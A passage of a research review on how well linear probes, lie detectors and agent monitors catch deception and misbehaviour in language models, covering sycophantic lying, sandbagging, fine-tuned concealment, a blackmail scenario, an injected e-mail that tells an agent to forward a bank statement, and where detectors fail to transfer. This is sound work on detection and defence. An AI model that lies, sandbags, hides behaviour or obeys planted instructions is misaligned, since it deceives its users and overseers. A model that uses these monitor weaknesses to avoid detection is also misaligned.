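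Even for simple statements about cities, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one learned without the question, and transfer between the two versions fell sharply at some layers. But with the question, a probe trained on single-step arithmetic classified simple facts almost perfectly. Whether a direction helps also depends on the task. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), using a direction from science questions to choose answers raised accuracy on world history by 13 to 22 points but lowered it by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

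A stricter threshold can't fix poor transfer. Azizian and colleagues tried to get a probe to accept less than 30% of wrong answers as correct on a dataset it hadn't trained on. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% on average. The strictest method they tried cut this to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has some directions that signal every kind of truth, some that signal only one kind, and others in between. A probe trained on one dataset may find a mixture of these.

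They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of statement:

- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical: a description of an action, with a verdict on whether it is wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, half of them false, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

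They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its own answers. They then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, they counted the response as a lie, which happened 8.5% of the time. Each lie had a matching honest case with the same question and biography, in which the user preferred the model's original answer.

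The other set uses the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest. They call this expectation-inverted lying. Whether a true statement can be a lie is a question of definition, like the disputes over what counts as harmful.

Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of data, with an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies, barely better than chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to get them backwards. A team that tested its truth probe only on the five kinds of statement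 would not have learned that it missed sycophantic lies.

A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best specialized probe. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that some directions are general to all domains, and that training on one domain usually fails to find them.

The gap between sycophancy and other kinds of truth seems to grow during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. In the base version of Llama-70B, probes trained on the factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. The chat version of Llama-8B scored 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't show cause and effect. In the two Qwen models they tried, the difference appeared only when they restricted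 the probes' weights much more heavily during training. A truth probe therefore needs retesting after post-training, even if it worked on the base model.

### Measuring whether two probes agree

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity between probes predicted transfer poorly because it counts every dimension of activation space equally. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions at each layer, but almost all the variation in their data lay along fewer than 100. Two probes can have completely different weights on the other dimensions and still give the same classifications.

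They therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weight vectors *A* and *B*, it is

similarity = (*A*ᵀΣ*B*) / √((*A*ᵀΣ*A*)(*B*ᵀΣ*B*)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. (The Mahalanobis distance used in anomaly detection does the reverse and gives less weight to directions with a lot of variation.) The formula has a simple meaning: it is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data.

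Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one dimension and 0.1 along another, and the two dimensions vary independently. One probe has weights (1, 5) and the other has (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. Weighting by the covariance of the activations changes the similarity to (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or 0.995. The probes differ only in their weights on the dimension that hardly varies, so they rank almost every case in the same order.

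In the experiments, *A* is a probe trained on one domain and *B* is a probe trained on the domain used for testing. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted *A*'s AUROC on the test domain almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line explains) of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because *B* is nearly perfect on its own domain, so a probe whose scores correlate with *B*'s has to do well there too.

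A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, works out why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution and the groups are equally large, then

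AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2) and similarity ≈ *s*/√(4 + *s*²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second formula assumes that *B* separates the groups very well. Both curves flatten as *s* grows, and the two effects nearly cancel. A similarity of 0.45 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a similarity of 0.71 to 0.92. The fit held across three models, several layers and other topics, with an R² of at least 0.93. It was weaker in simulated data that mixed balanced test sets with ones in which one class was rare (0.84).

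A team can't use the measure to predict whether its probe will catch an unfamiliar kind of lie, because computing it requires labelled data from the new domain, and with those labels the team could measure the AUROC directly. The measure is more useful for interpreting earlier results. Low ordinary cosine similarities, such as those Azizian and colleagues report, don't by themselves show that two tasks have no signal in common. But a better similarity measure doesn't change the fact that their probes failed when applied to other tasks.

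### Does joint training find a general signal?

A probe that scores well on every domain it was trained on may rely on one signal common to all of them, or on a sum of separate signals, one for each domain.

Take two domains whose activations have two components. In domain 1, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). In domain 2, true statements are at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The two truth directions are perpendicular, so the domains share no signal at all. A probe trained on domain 1 has weights (1, 0) and gives every statement in domain 2 a score of 0. Now add the two directions to get a probe with weights (1, 1):

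| Data | True statements | False statements | Score if true | Score if false | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | +1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Domain 2 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | +1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| New domain 3 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New domain 4 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | +1 | 0.0 |

The combined probe is perfect on both training domains, even though neither specialist works on the other's domain. Ying and colleagues found this pattern with the sets of lies. But the combined probe is at chance on domain 3 and gets domain 4 backwards. The same construction works for any number of domains with perpendicular directions, and a model with thousands of dimensions has room for many such directions.

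Adding directions can make a probe less accurate, because the combined probe picks up the random variation in activations along every domain's direction. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 along each direction, a specialist probe has an AUROC of 0.998, while the sum of ten directions has about 0.81. Ying's joint probe did only slightly worse than the specialists, so it could be a sum of their directions only if activations in one domain vary little along the directions of the others. That is possible, since the activations vary along so few dimensions.

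Azizian and colleagues added up the weights of seven separately trained probes and got about the same AUROC as training one probe on all seven datasets. Both did slightly worse than the specialized probes. This result alone doesn't confirm that the directions are nearly perpendicular, although they argue that it does, because probes that all pointed the same way would also add up to a good probe. But a probe trained on only six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh, which suggests that joint training had mostly collected separate signals.

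The expectation-inverted lies give another reason to doubt that Ying's joint probe measures truth in the ordinary sense. In this set the true statements are the lies, so a probe that always scored true statements higher would label the set backwards. The joint probe classifies both this set and the ordinary statements correctly. It may detect a broader signal, such as whether a statement fits what the context calls for, or it may combine one signal for ordinary statements with another for this prompt.

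### What the erasure experiments add

Ying and colleagues tried to separate general from domain-specific directions by removing them one at a time. They trained a probe on all the domains, deleted its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. Five rounds gave five mutually perpendicular directions, all with high accuracy across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. They then removed directions common to only some of the domains. The remaining activations still contained directions that worked well in a single domain and were near chance in the others.

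This rules out the simplest version of the sum explanation, in which each domain has exactly one direction of its own. In the two-dimensional example, any probe perpendicular to (1, 1) has weights of opposite signs, so it gets one of the two domains backwards. Repeated removal would therefore yield only one direction that works for both. The sum explanation remains possible if each domain has several directions of its own, and the later rounds of the experiment did find several specific directions in each domain. For example, if domain 1 has *a*₁ and *a*₂, and domain 2 has *b*₁ and *b*₂, then *a*₁ + *b*₁ and *a*₂ + *b*₂ are perpendicular and each classifies both domains.

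A second experiment is better evidence of real overlap. The researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognize one of the five kinds of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. The new probes were still near-perfect on their own data but no longer transferred to some of the other domains. If no directions were shared between domains, erasing one domain's directions would not have affected transfer between two others. The five kinds of truth therefore seem to share directions in overlapping groups. In a mathematical model that Ying and colleagues fitted to the transfer and erasure results, most of the signal came from directions shared by three to six domains.

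Ying and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect a model's output. In Llama-8B, they added a direction to the activations while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probabilities of the correct answer and an incorrect one of the same type. Most of the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one, by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions learned from factual data. The general direction also included variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the odds even more. One explanation they offer is that the general directions are combinations of specific ones and only the specific ones influence the output. A monitor could still use such a combination, since it only has to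 read the activations, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to work on a new kind of lie.

Leaving a whole domain out of training is a stricter test because the probe can't include that domain's own direction in the sum. The joint probe scored high on sycophantic lies, but its training data included them. The paper's closest result to a test that leaves out a domain is the AUROC of 0.62 for probes trained on the factual kinds of truth. Researchers who left out whole datasets or tasks got mixed results. Liu reported 69% accuracy, the newer models Cho tested had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.91, and Azizian found large drops. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data available but warn that new kinds of deception may still get past the detector.

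## Does a probe for one kind of deception beat a general deception probe?

A probe trained on many kinds of deception may still miss a new one, so a team could instead build a separate probe for each kind it worries about. Natarajan and colleagues recommend this after comparing probes for 16 kinds of deception. Their matched probes did better than the usual general probe, but the researchers picked the best match for each dataset after seeing the results, and the general probe was fairly weak.

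### How an instruction-pair probe works

The probes in this comparison follow a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researchers took simple factual sentences, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and inserted each one as the model's reply in two conversations. They instructed the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one conversation, and a dishonest person in the other. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations which instruction came before the reply.

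The reply is the same in both conversations, so the probe can only use the instruction's effect on the activations. Training also leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so the activations stop at about "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false. The probe is supposed to learn the intention to deceive, unlike the truth probes in the previous section, which learned from true and false statements.

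In early results, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce its reported recall of 96% at a false positive rate of 1% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. When they corrected the threshold, recall on a role-play dataset fell to 73.2%.

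The probe also raises false alarms on fiction and role-play. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about outright lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

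von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found more systematic evidence of this problem. They had models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer came with a character's instructions and every true answer with the assistant's, so the instructions alone gave away the label. When the researchers put both answers after the character's instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

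In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one followed it. For instance, when the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". The probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually scored the correct answer as more deceptive. The probe seems to respond partly to whether a reply follows instructions.

### Sixteen kinds of deception and ten datasets

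Natarajan and colleagues kept the design but changed the instructions. They took 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and white lies, from a 1991 book edited by Druckman and Bjork, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each. For concealment, the honest instruction is to be transparent about the basis for claims, and the dishonest one is to hide how the model knows things or omit relevant context. Claude also wrote 34 rewordings of the general honest/dishonest contrast and seven control pairs about harmless behavior such as joking.

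They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. In an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among its possible causes, the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

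These shares depend on which options the experiment included. Adding very bad instructions would raise the first figure, and adding very bad layers would lower it. The result also doesn't show that each kind of deception needs its own instructions, since the same pair could have been best on every dataset. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But two instructions can differ in tone, in the character they describe and in what counts as obeying them, and a probe could use any of these differences.

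They then tested the probes on ten datasets of responses that the model wrote itself. Five came from MASK, and the others included sandbagging and a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something false.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Labels used from the test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 | None |
| Best single pair | 0.721 | 50 cases from each of three datasets |
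| Best of the 16 kinds for each dataset | 0.797 | All of them |
| Trained on each dataset itself | At least 0.993 on nine of ten | 80% of each dataset |

The first figure measures transfer, but it averages very different scores. The default probe scored 0.984 on the convincing game and 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts, where it ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 63% of the time. Half of the datasets come from MASK, so the average also depends heavily on the situations in that benchmark.

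The second figure, 0.721, is a fair estimate for one well-chosen instruction pair, because the researchers chose the probe using one set of cases and tested it on another. (AI Liar, one of the three datasets used for this choice, is listed with 54 cases. If that includes the 50 set aside for choosing the probe, only four were left for the test.) But the figure is a poor estimate of how good a general probe could be, because each candidate was trained on a single instruction pair and the comparison doesn't include a probe trained on all the pairs together.

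A team would get 0.797 if it always knew which of the 16 probes would do best on a dataset, but this result doesn't show that anyone can choose the right probe in advance. The last figure shows that the activations contain enough information to reproduce each dataset's labels, though some of that information may be dataset shortcuts. It doesn't measure how well each probe would detect the same kind of deception outside that dataset.

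The gains from matching were uneven:

| Dataset | Default pair | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The known-facts dataset accounts for 30% of the total gain over the default probe. The average gain is 0.108 across all ten datasets and 0.084 without that one. On several datasets, the matched probe is still too weak to be much use as a monitor.

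### How much of the gain comes from picking the winner?

The best of several measurements tends to be one that was lucky. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.72 on some dataset, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to score about

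0.72 + 1.77 × 0.02 = 0.755,

which is 0.035 too high, even though there was nothing to choose between the probes.

An error of 0.02 is plausible. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.7, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.036 on a dataset with 80 honest and 120 dishonest responses, roughly the size of the known-facts dataset. But all 16 probes score the same responses, so they share much of that error, and the shared part doesn't affect their ranking. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the part that differs between probes has a standard deviation of 0.036 × √0.3, or about 0.02.

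An inflation of 0.035 would explain almost half of the 0.076 gap between the matched probes and the best single pair, and about a third of the gap between the matched probes and the default. The true inflation is probably smaller, because inflation is greatest when the probes are equally good. Luck also can't explain the 0.323 gain on known facts.

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the best probe on each dataset had won by luck. They randomly split each dataset in half ten times, each time picking the best of the 16 probes on one half and ranking all of them on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time. The ranking was very stable on the dataset where the model is told to deceive, with the same winner in all ten splits. It was much less stable for doubling down, where the rank correlation between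 the halves was only 0.20.

So some probes are better suited to some datasets. But this method needs labels from the target dataset, and a team that has them could train a probe on them directly. Ranks also don't show how much the chosen probe gains. The chosen probe's average AUROC on the second half would be a fairer figure than 0.797.

Natarajan and colleagues also tested the case where a team knows only what kind of deception it fears. They generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds by asking the model either to behave in that way or not to, in different words from the training instructions. The matched probe ranked in the top 3 in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. It beat the default probe in 12 cases, compared with about 8 expected if the two were equally good.

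This is the best evidence that matching can work in advance, but it is modest. The matched probe was outside the top three half the time, and the test data, much like the training data, came from instructions to deceive. Real deception may not come with an instruction or fit one of the 16 descriptions.

Natarajan and colleagues could also have picked the best of 16 generic rewordings for each dataset, to estimate how much a team gains just from having 16 probes to choose from. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on a different detector in *The Geometry of Lies*. Its direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. Adding ten characters chosen for a particular kind of lie, denying knowledge, raised the average AUROC by 0.101 on Llama 3.3 70B. But about one in six random additions to random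 sets of characters raised it as much, so the improvement may have had little to do with the choice of characters.

### Are there really sixteen kinds?

Some of the 16 probes are close to duplicates. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped them by the correlations between their scores, the deception probes fell into four clusters:

- Evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85.
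- Bluffing, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and lying under pressure (0.53).
- Backstabbing, hoaxes and pretense (0.59).
- Counterfeit, meaning made-up sources, on its own.

The control probes formed a fifth cluster, so a team might cover most of this range with about four probes. Having fewer distinct probes would also reduce the inflation due to chance. With four independent probes and the same error of 0.02, the expected inflation falls from 0.035 to 0.021.

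The synthetic tests also suggest that different kinds of deception share a common signal. Matched probes scored 0.999 on evasion, 0.993 on hoaxes and 0.989 on forgery, but many of the other probes also did well on these datasets. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly detect a general intent to deceive.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that a probe for one kind of deception can contain much of what is needed to detect another. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it hid the trading in a report, and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then limited the probe to about 15 well-chosen principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.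 With the same training data, its AUROC rose to 0.929 on the report and 0.832 on sandbagging.

The right components were hard to find without labels from the new dataset. When a language model chose them by reading examples from the training data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The original probe had relied most on components that did not transfer. This fits the mixture of general and specific truth directions described in the previous section and suggests that some of the apparent differences between kinds of deception come from how researchers train the probes.

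*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* instead proposes linear probes for 18 indicators of misaligned thinking, which are meant to cover behaviors such as deception, sandbagging and self-preservation.

### Better general probes

Training on the default instruction pair is one of the simplest ways to build a general probe, and training on more instructions has not helped so far. Cooney and colleagues retrained the default probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues and tested both versions on lies that models told for many reasons. Across 31 models, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest cases correctly passed) was 0.81 with the varied data and 0.84 with the original. Balanced accuracy rose with the varied data from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

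Probes did better on unfamiliar datasets when they were trained on several datasets of different lies. Al Zami and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. When probes were trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, the average was 0.850. This gain of 0.118 is slightly larger than the one Natarajan and colleagues got from matching with hindsight, although the models and datasets differ.

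The character-based direction transferred even better, scoring 0.916, and needed no labelled lies. It also beat the single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.453, below chance. Despite its high average, it isn't a reliable alarm. With thresholds set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

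A high AUROC can be misleading on one dataset, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. An instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama and 0.936 at layer 40, so the layer can matter a lot for a particular kind of lie even if it explains little of the variation on average. But at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies. Checking only whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, because the model claims to know the answer in most of the honest replies.

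von Klinski and colleagues built a general probe by removing a specific shortcut. Their training data consists of simple facts, negated facts and questions for which the instructions demand the wrong answer. In the last group the false reply obeys the instructions and the true one breaks them, so a probe that tracks obedience gets these examples backwards. On Llama, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 when true and false answers shared a character's instructions, compared with 0.438 for the default instruction pair. It was perfect on the formatting test.

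They designed the probe with these tests in mind, so its scores on other problems will probably be lower. The tests use short factual answers, so they provide little evidence about how well the probe detects evasion or concealment, where every statement may be true. The probe also treats a character's false statements as lies, but Natarajan and colleagues expect developers to want a detector that ignores harmless role-play. In a storytelling app, the behavior that helps the new probe on this benchmark could cause many false alarms.

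None of these studies compares matched probes with a strong joint probe on the same unfamiliar lies. The existing evidence favors a matched probe over the default probe when a team knows which kind of deception it is looking for, but it doesn't show that a matched probe beats the best general probe the team could build.

### Training on lies the model wrote itself

Researchers train instruction-pair probes on sentences they insert as the model's reply, but a deployed probe has to classify text the model writes itself. Kirch and colleagues (November 2025) studied this mismatch, and Al Zami and colleagues cite them for the finding that probes perform worse when trained on text the model didn't write. If so, the poor transfer of a general probe may be partly due to artificial training data rather than differences between kinds of deception.

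Al Zami and colleagues' own results support this. They trained one probe on instruction pairs and another on 3,285 of Llama's own responses, about half of them lies. On five datasets that neither probe had trained on, the second probe's average AUROC was 0.100 higher. The two training sets also differ in subject and in the variety of their instructions, so the gain may not come entirely from using Llama's own responses.

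Detectors trained on a model's own lies can still generalize poorly to new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. These detectors are fine-tuned language models rather than probes. Training on half of the kinds of lie raised AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than prompting alone. Adding more kinds to the training data did not help.

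Detectors mostly transferred to deception that resembled their training examples on the surface. A detector trained on a model's false denials that it could handle ASCII text art also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve claims of inability. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. Uncertain labels may explain some of the failures, because a check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training.

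Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide certain behaviors, such as using a belief about the user's gender while denying it. The default instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these models. It also performed at chance when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, so the unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make the probe fail, even without fine-tuning.

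A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret, though its median on the fine-tuned models was only 0.65. Asking a suitable question may therefore help more than targeting a narrower kind of deception, but it requires an extra exchange with the model.

### Probes that recognize the situation

A probe for one kind of deception may also learn the circumstances in which that kind usually occurs. This is a particular problem for teams that want to stop an agent before it acts. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested three ways of predicting misbehavior from activations, and all three failed.

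The first probe used the difference between a misbehaving fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the original model. It separated the two models perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but it never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe course of action. A probe can therefore identify a model trained to misbehave without identifying when that model is about to misbehave.

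For the second, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe response and used its activations to predict what it would do next. The activations predicted the prompt's subject almost perfectly (0.999), but the best probe for future behavior had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject and testing on another brought no gain in five of six pairings.

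The third used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B during a scenario in which the model could commit blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, and adding them to the activations affected behavior. However, the effects looked less specific to emotion when compared with those of directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and weather. When two prompts had the same opening, the model's internal states were also indistinguishable until the prompts first differed, so nothing in the opening could have predicted how the runs would diverge.

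A deception probe can fail in the same way if the lies in its training data were told under pressure and the honest answers were given to ordinary questions. It would then flag a spokesperson who answers a hostile question truthfully. To rule this out, a team needs honest and deceptive responses to the same situation, and situations that were absent from training.

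## Do monitors of AI agents carry over to new benchmarks?

A detector trained on one collection of agent runs can be nearly perfect on new runs from that collection and no better than chance on runs from another. Abbasi and colleagues found this with several detector designs. A prompted monitor transferred much better in the same tests, but most of its alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. Other experiments show that a prompted monitor can fail on a new kind of attack because of the question in its prompt.

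### How an agent gets hijacked

An agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step it reads the conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as an e-mail client. The tool's output is added to the conversation before the next step. A trace is the record of these messages, tool calls and outputs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the week's e-mails. One e-mail contains an instruction, worded as if it came from the user, to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The agent receives the user's request and the e-mail in the same stream of text and may follow both. People do forward bank statements, so the resulting call to the e-mail tool is suspicious only because the user asked for a summary.

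Agents often ignore planted instructions, but the attacker's text is in the trace either way. A detector that looks for this text will therefore flag failed attempts as well as successful hijacks. That may be fine if a team wants to know about every attempt, but it's a problem if they want to know which agents did something harmful.

### What eleven evaluations left out

The eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited had other gaps besides unrealistically high attack rates. None varied the share of attacks, and only four reported a measure such as AUROC that doesn't depend on a single threshold. Six included no test on a second benchmark, and the other five had only partial ones. For example, the outside datasets used to test the detector Trajectory Guard contained anomalies but no harmless traces, so they could not reveal false alarms. The evaluation of another detector, Praetor,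 took harmless traces from one benchmark and attacks from another, which lets a detector do well by telling the two benchmarks apart.

The way researchers split their data can also inflate results. In one audited paper, on a detector called MCPShield, AUROC was up to 25.8 points higher with random splits than with splits in which no task appeared in both the training and test data. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed evaluations that did better.

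### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer directly by training five detectors on AgentDrift and running them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tools' outputs. AgentDrift's traces are synthetic, while AgentDojo's are 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless runs recorded from five commercial models. As a control, the researchers also trained each design on AgentDojo and tested it there on user tasks it had not seen in training, to check whether a detector of that design can find hijacks in AgentDojo at all.

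| What the detector reads | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features of behavior, such as trace length | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| The same features plus counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| The sequence of tools, plus the ten features | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| An embedding (a vector summarizing the text) of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
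| All the words in the trace | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All five AUROCs in the middle column are statistically indistinguishable from chance. At the threshold set on AgentDrift, the detector with tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless AgentDojo traces and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The word-based detector flagged no traces.

The control results suggest that at least the last three designs could have detected the hijacks with the right training data. But the three designs that don't read the text may have relied partly on the attackers' particular goals. When Abbasi and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar goals within AgentDojo, their AUROCs were only 0.645 to 0.719.

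The experiment can't show which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure. They differ in their tools, the models that produced the traces, how the attacks were built and the definition of a successful attack. For instance, when an attacker tries to stop the agent from working, AgentDojo counts any run with an unfinished user task as hijacked. The researchers also tested only one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and they had few harmless traces.

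### Generator templates and fixed attack strings

In AgentDrift, each category of trace was generated from its own template, so the wording reveals the category. The token "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training traces and 85% of the failed attacks, but in only 5% of the hijacked traces. Removing all the digits changed the word-based detector's AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other words also reveal the template.

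AgentDojo has a simpler dataset shortcut. At least one of five fixed attack strings appears in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones, so a rule that searches for these strings has an AUROC of 0.998. But the strings also appear in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the same rule would have an AUROC of about 0.52 at separating successful attacks from unsuccessful ones.

Probes can learn the same shortcut. Sinha (2026) tested probes on AgentDojo tasks with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*. The agent made an unsafe tool call in 141 cases, saw an attack but stayed safe in 99, and faced no attack in 40. A probe trained to separate the unsafe cases from all the others perfectly distinguished attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones. It was much worse at predicting, before the agent acted, whether an attacked agent would comply (AUROC 0.672).

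Training only on attacked cases raised this to 0.763 for the same type of probe and 0.853 for a logistic regression probe, so about half of the improvement came from the new training data and half from the better classifier. A classifier that read only the visible text reached 0.855, so using activations gave no advantage here. Sinha suggests that poor training contrasts might explain why Fomin, David and LeVi failed to predict misbehavior from activations (see the previous section), but did not rerun their experiments.

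The model also affects what a probe learns from mixed training data. On OLMo-2-7B, the probe learned to detect both whether an attack was present and whether the agent complied. On Mistral-7B, it learned to predict compliance, but it tended to score clean cases as more dangerous than attacks the agent resisted.

### When half of the tools are new

A company's agents regularly get new tools, and detectors that rely on tool names may not be able to interpret them. Abbasi and colleagues measure tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appears in the harmless training traces. With AgentDrift as the training data and AgentDojo as the test data, coverage was only 7.5%.

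The researchers hid a growing share of the tool names in AgentDrift's test data and left the rest of each trace unchanged, to isolate the effect of new tools. The table shows AUROC for the two simplest detectors.

| Tool coverage | Behavior only | Behavior plus tool counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 77.5% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48.3% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 22.5% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

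The detector with tool counts is clearly better than the simpler detector when all the tools are known. The two are practically tied when about half the tools are unknown, and the simpler detector is better when more are unknown. The score of the detector that reads the sequence of tools fell even further, from 0.936 to 0.674. A team that compared the detectors only on familiar tools would have chosen the one that did worst on new tools.

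The reason is that the detectors receive inputs they never saw in training. The second detector's score has the form

score = behavior part + tool part + constant.

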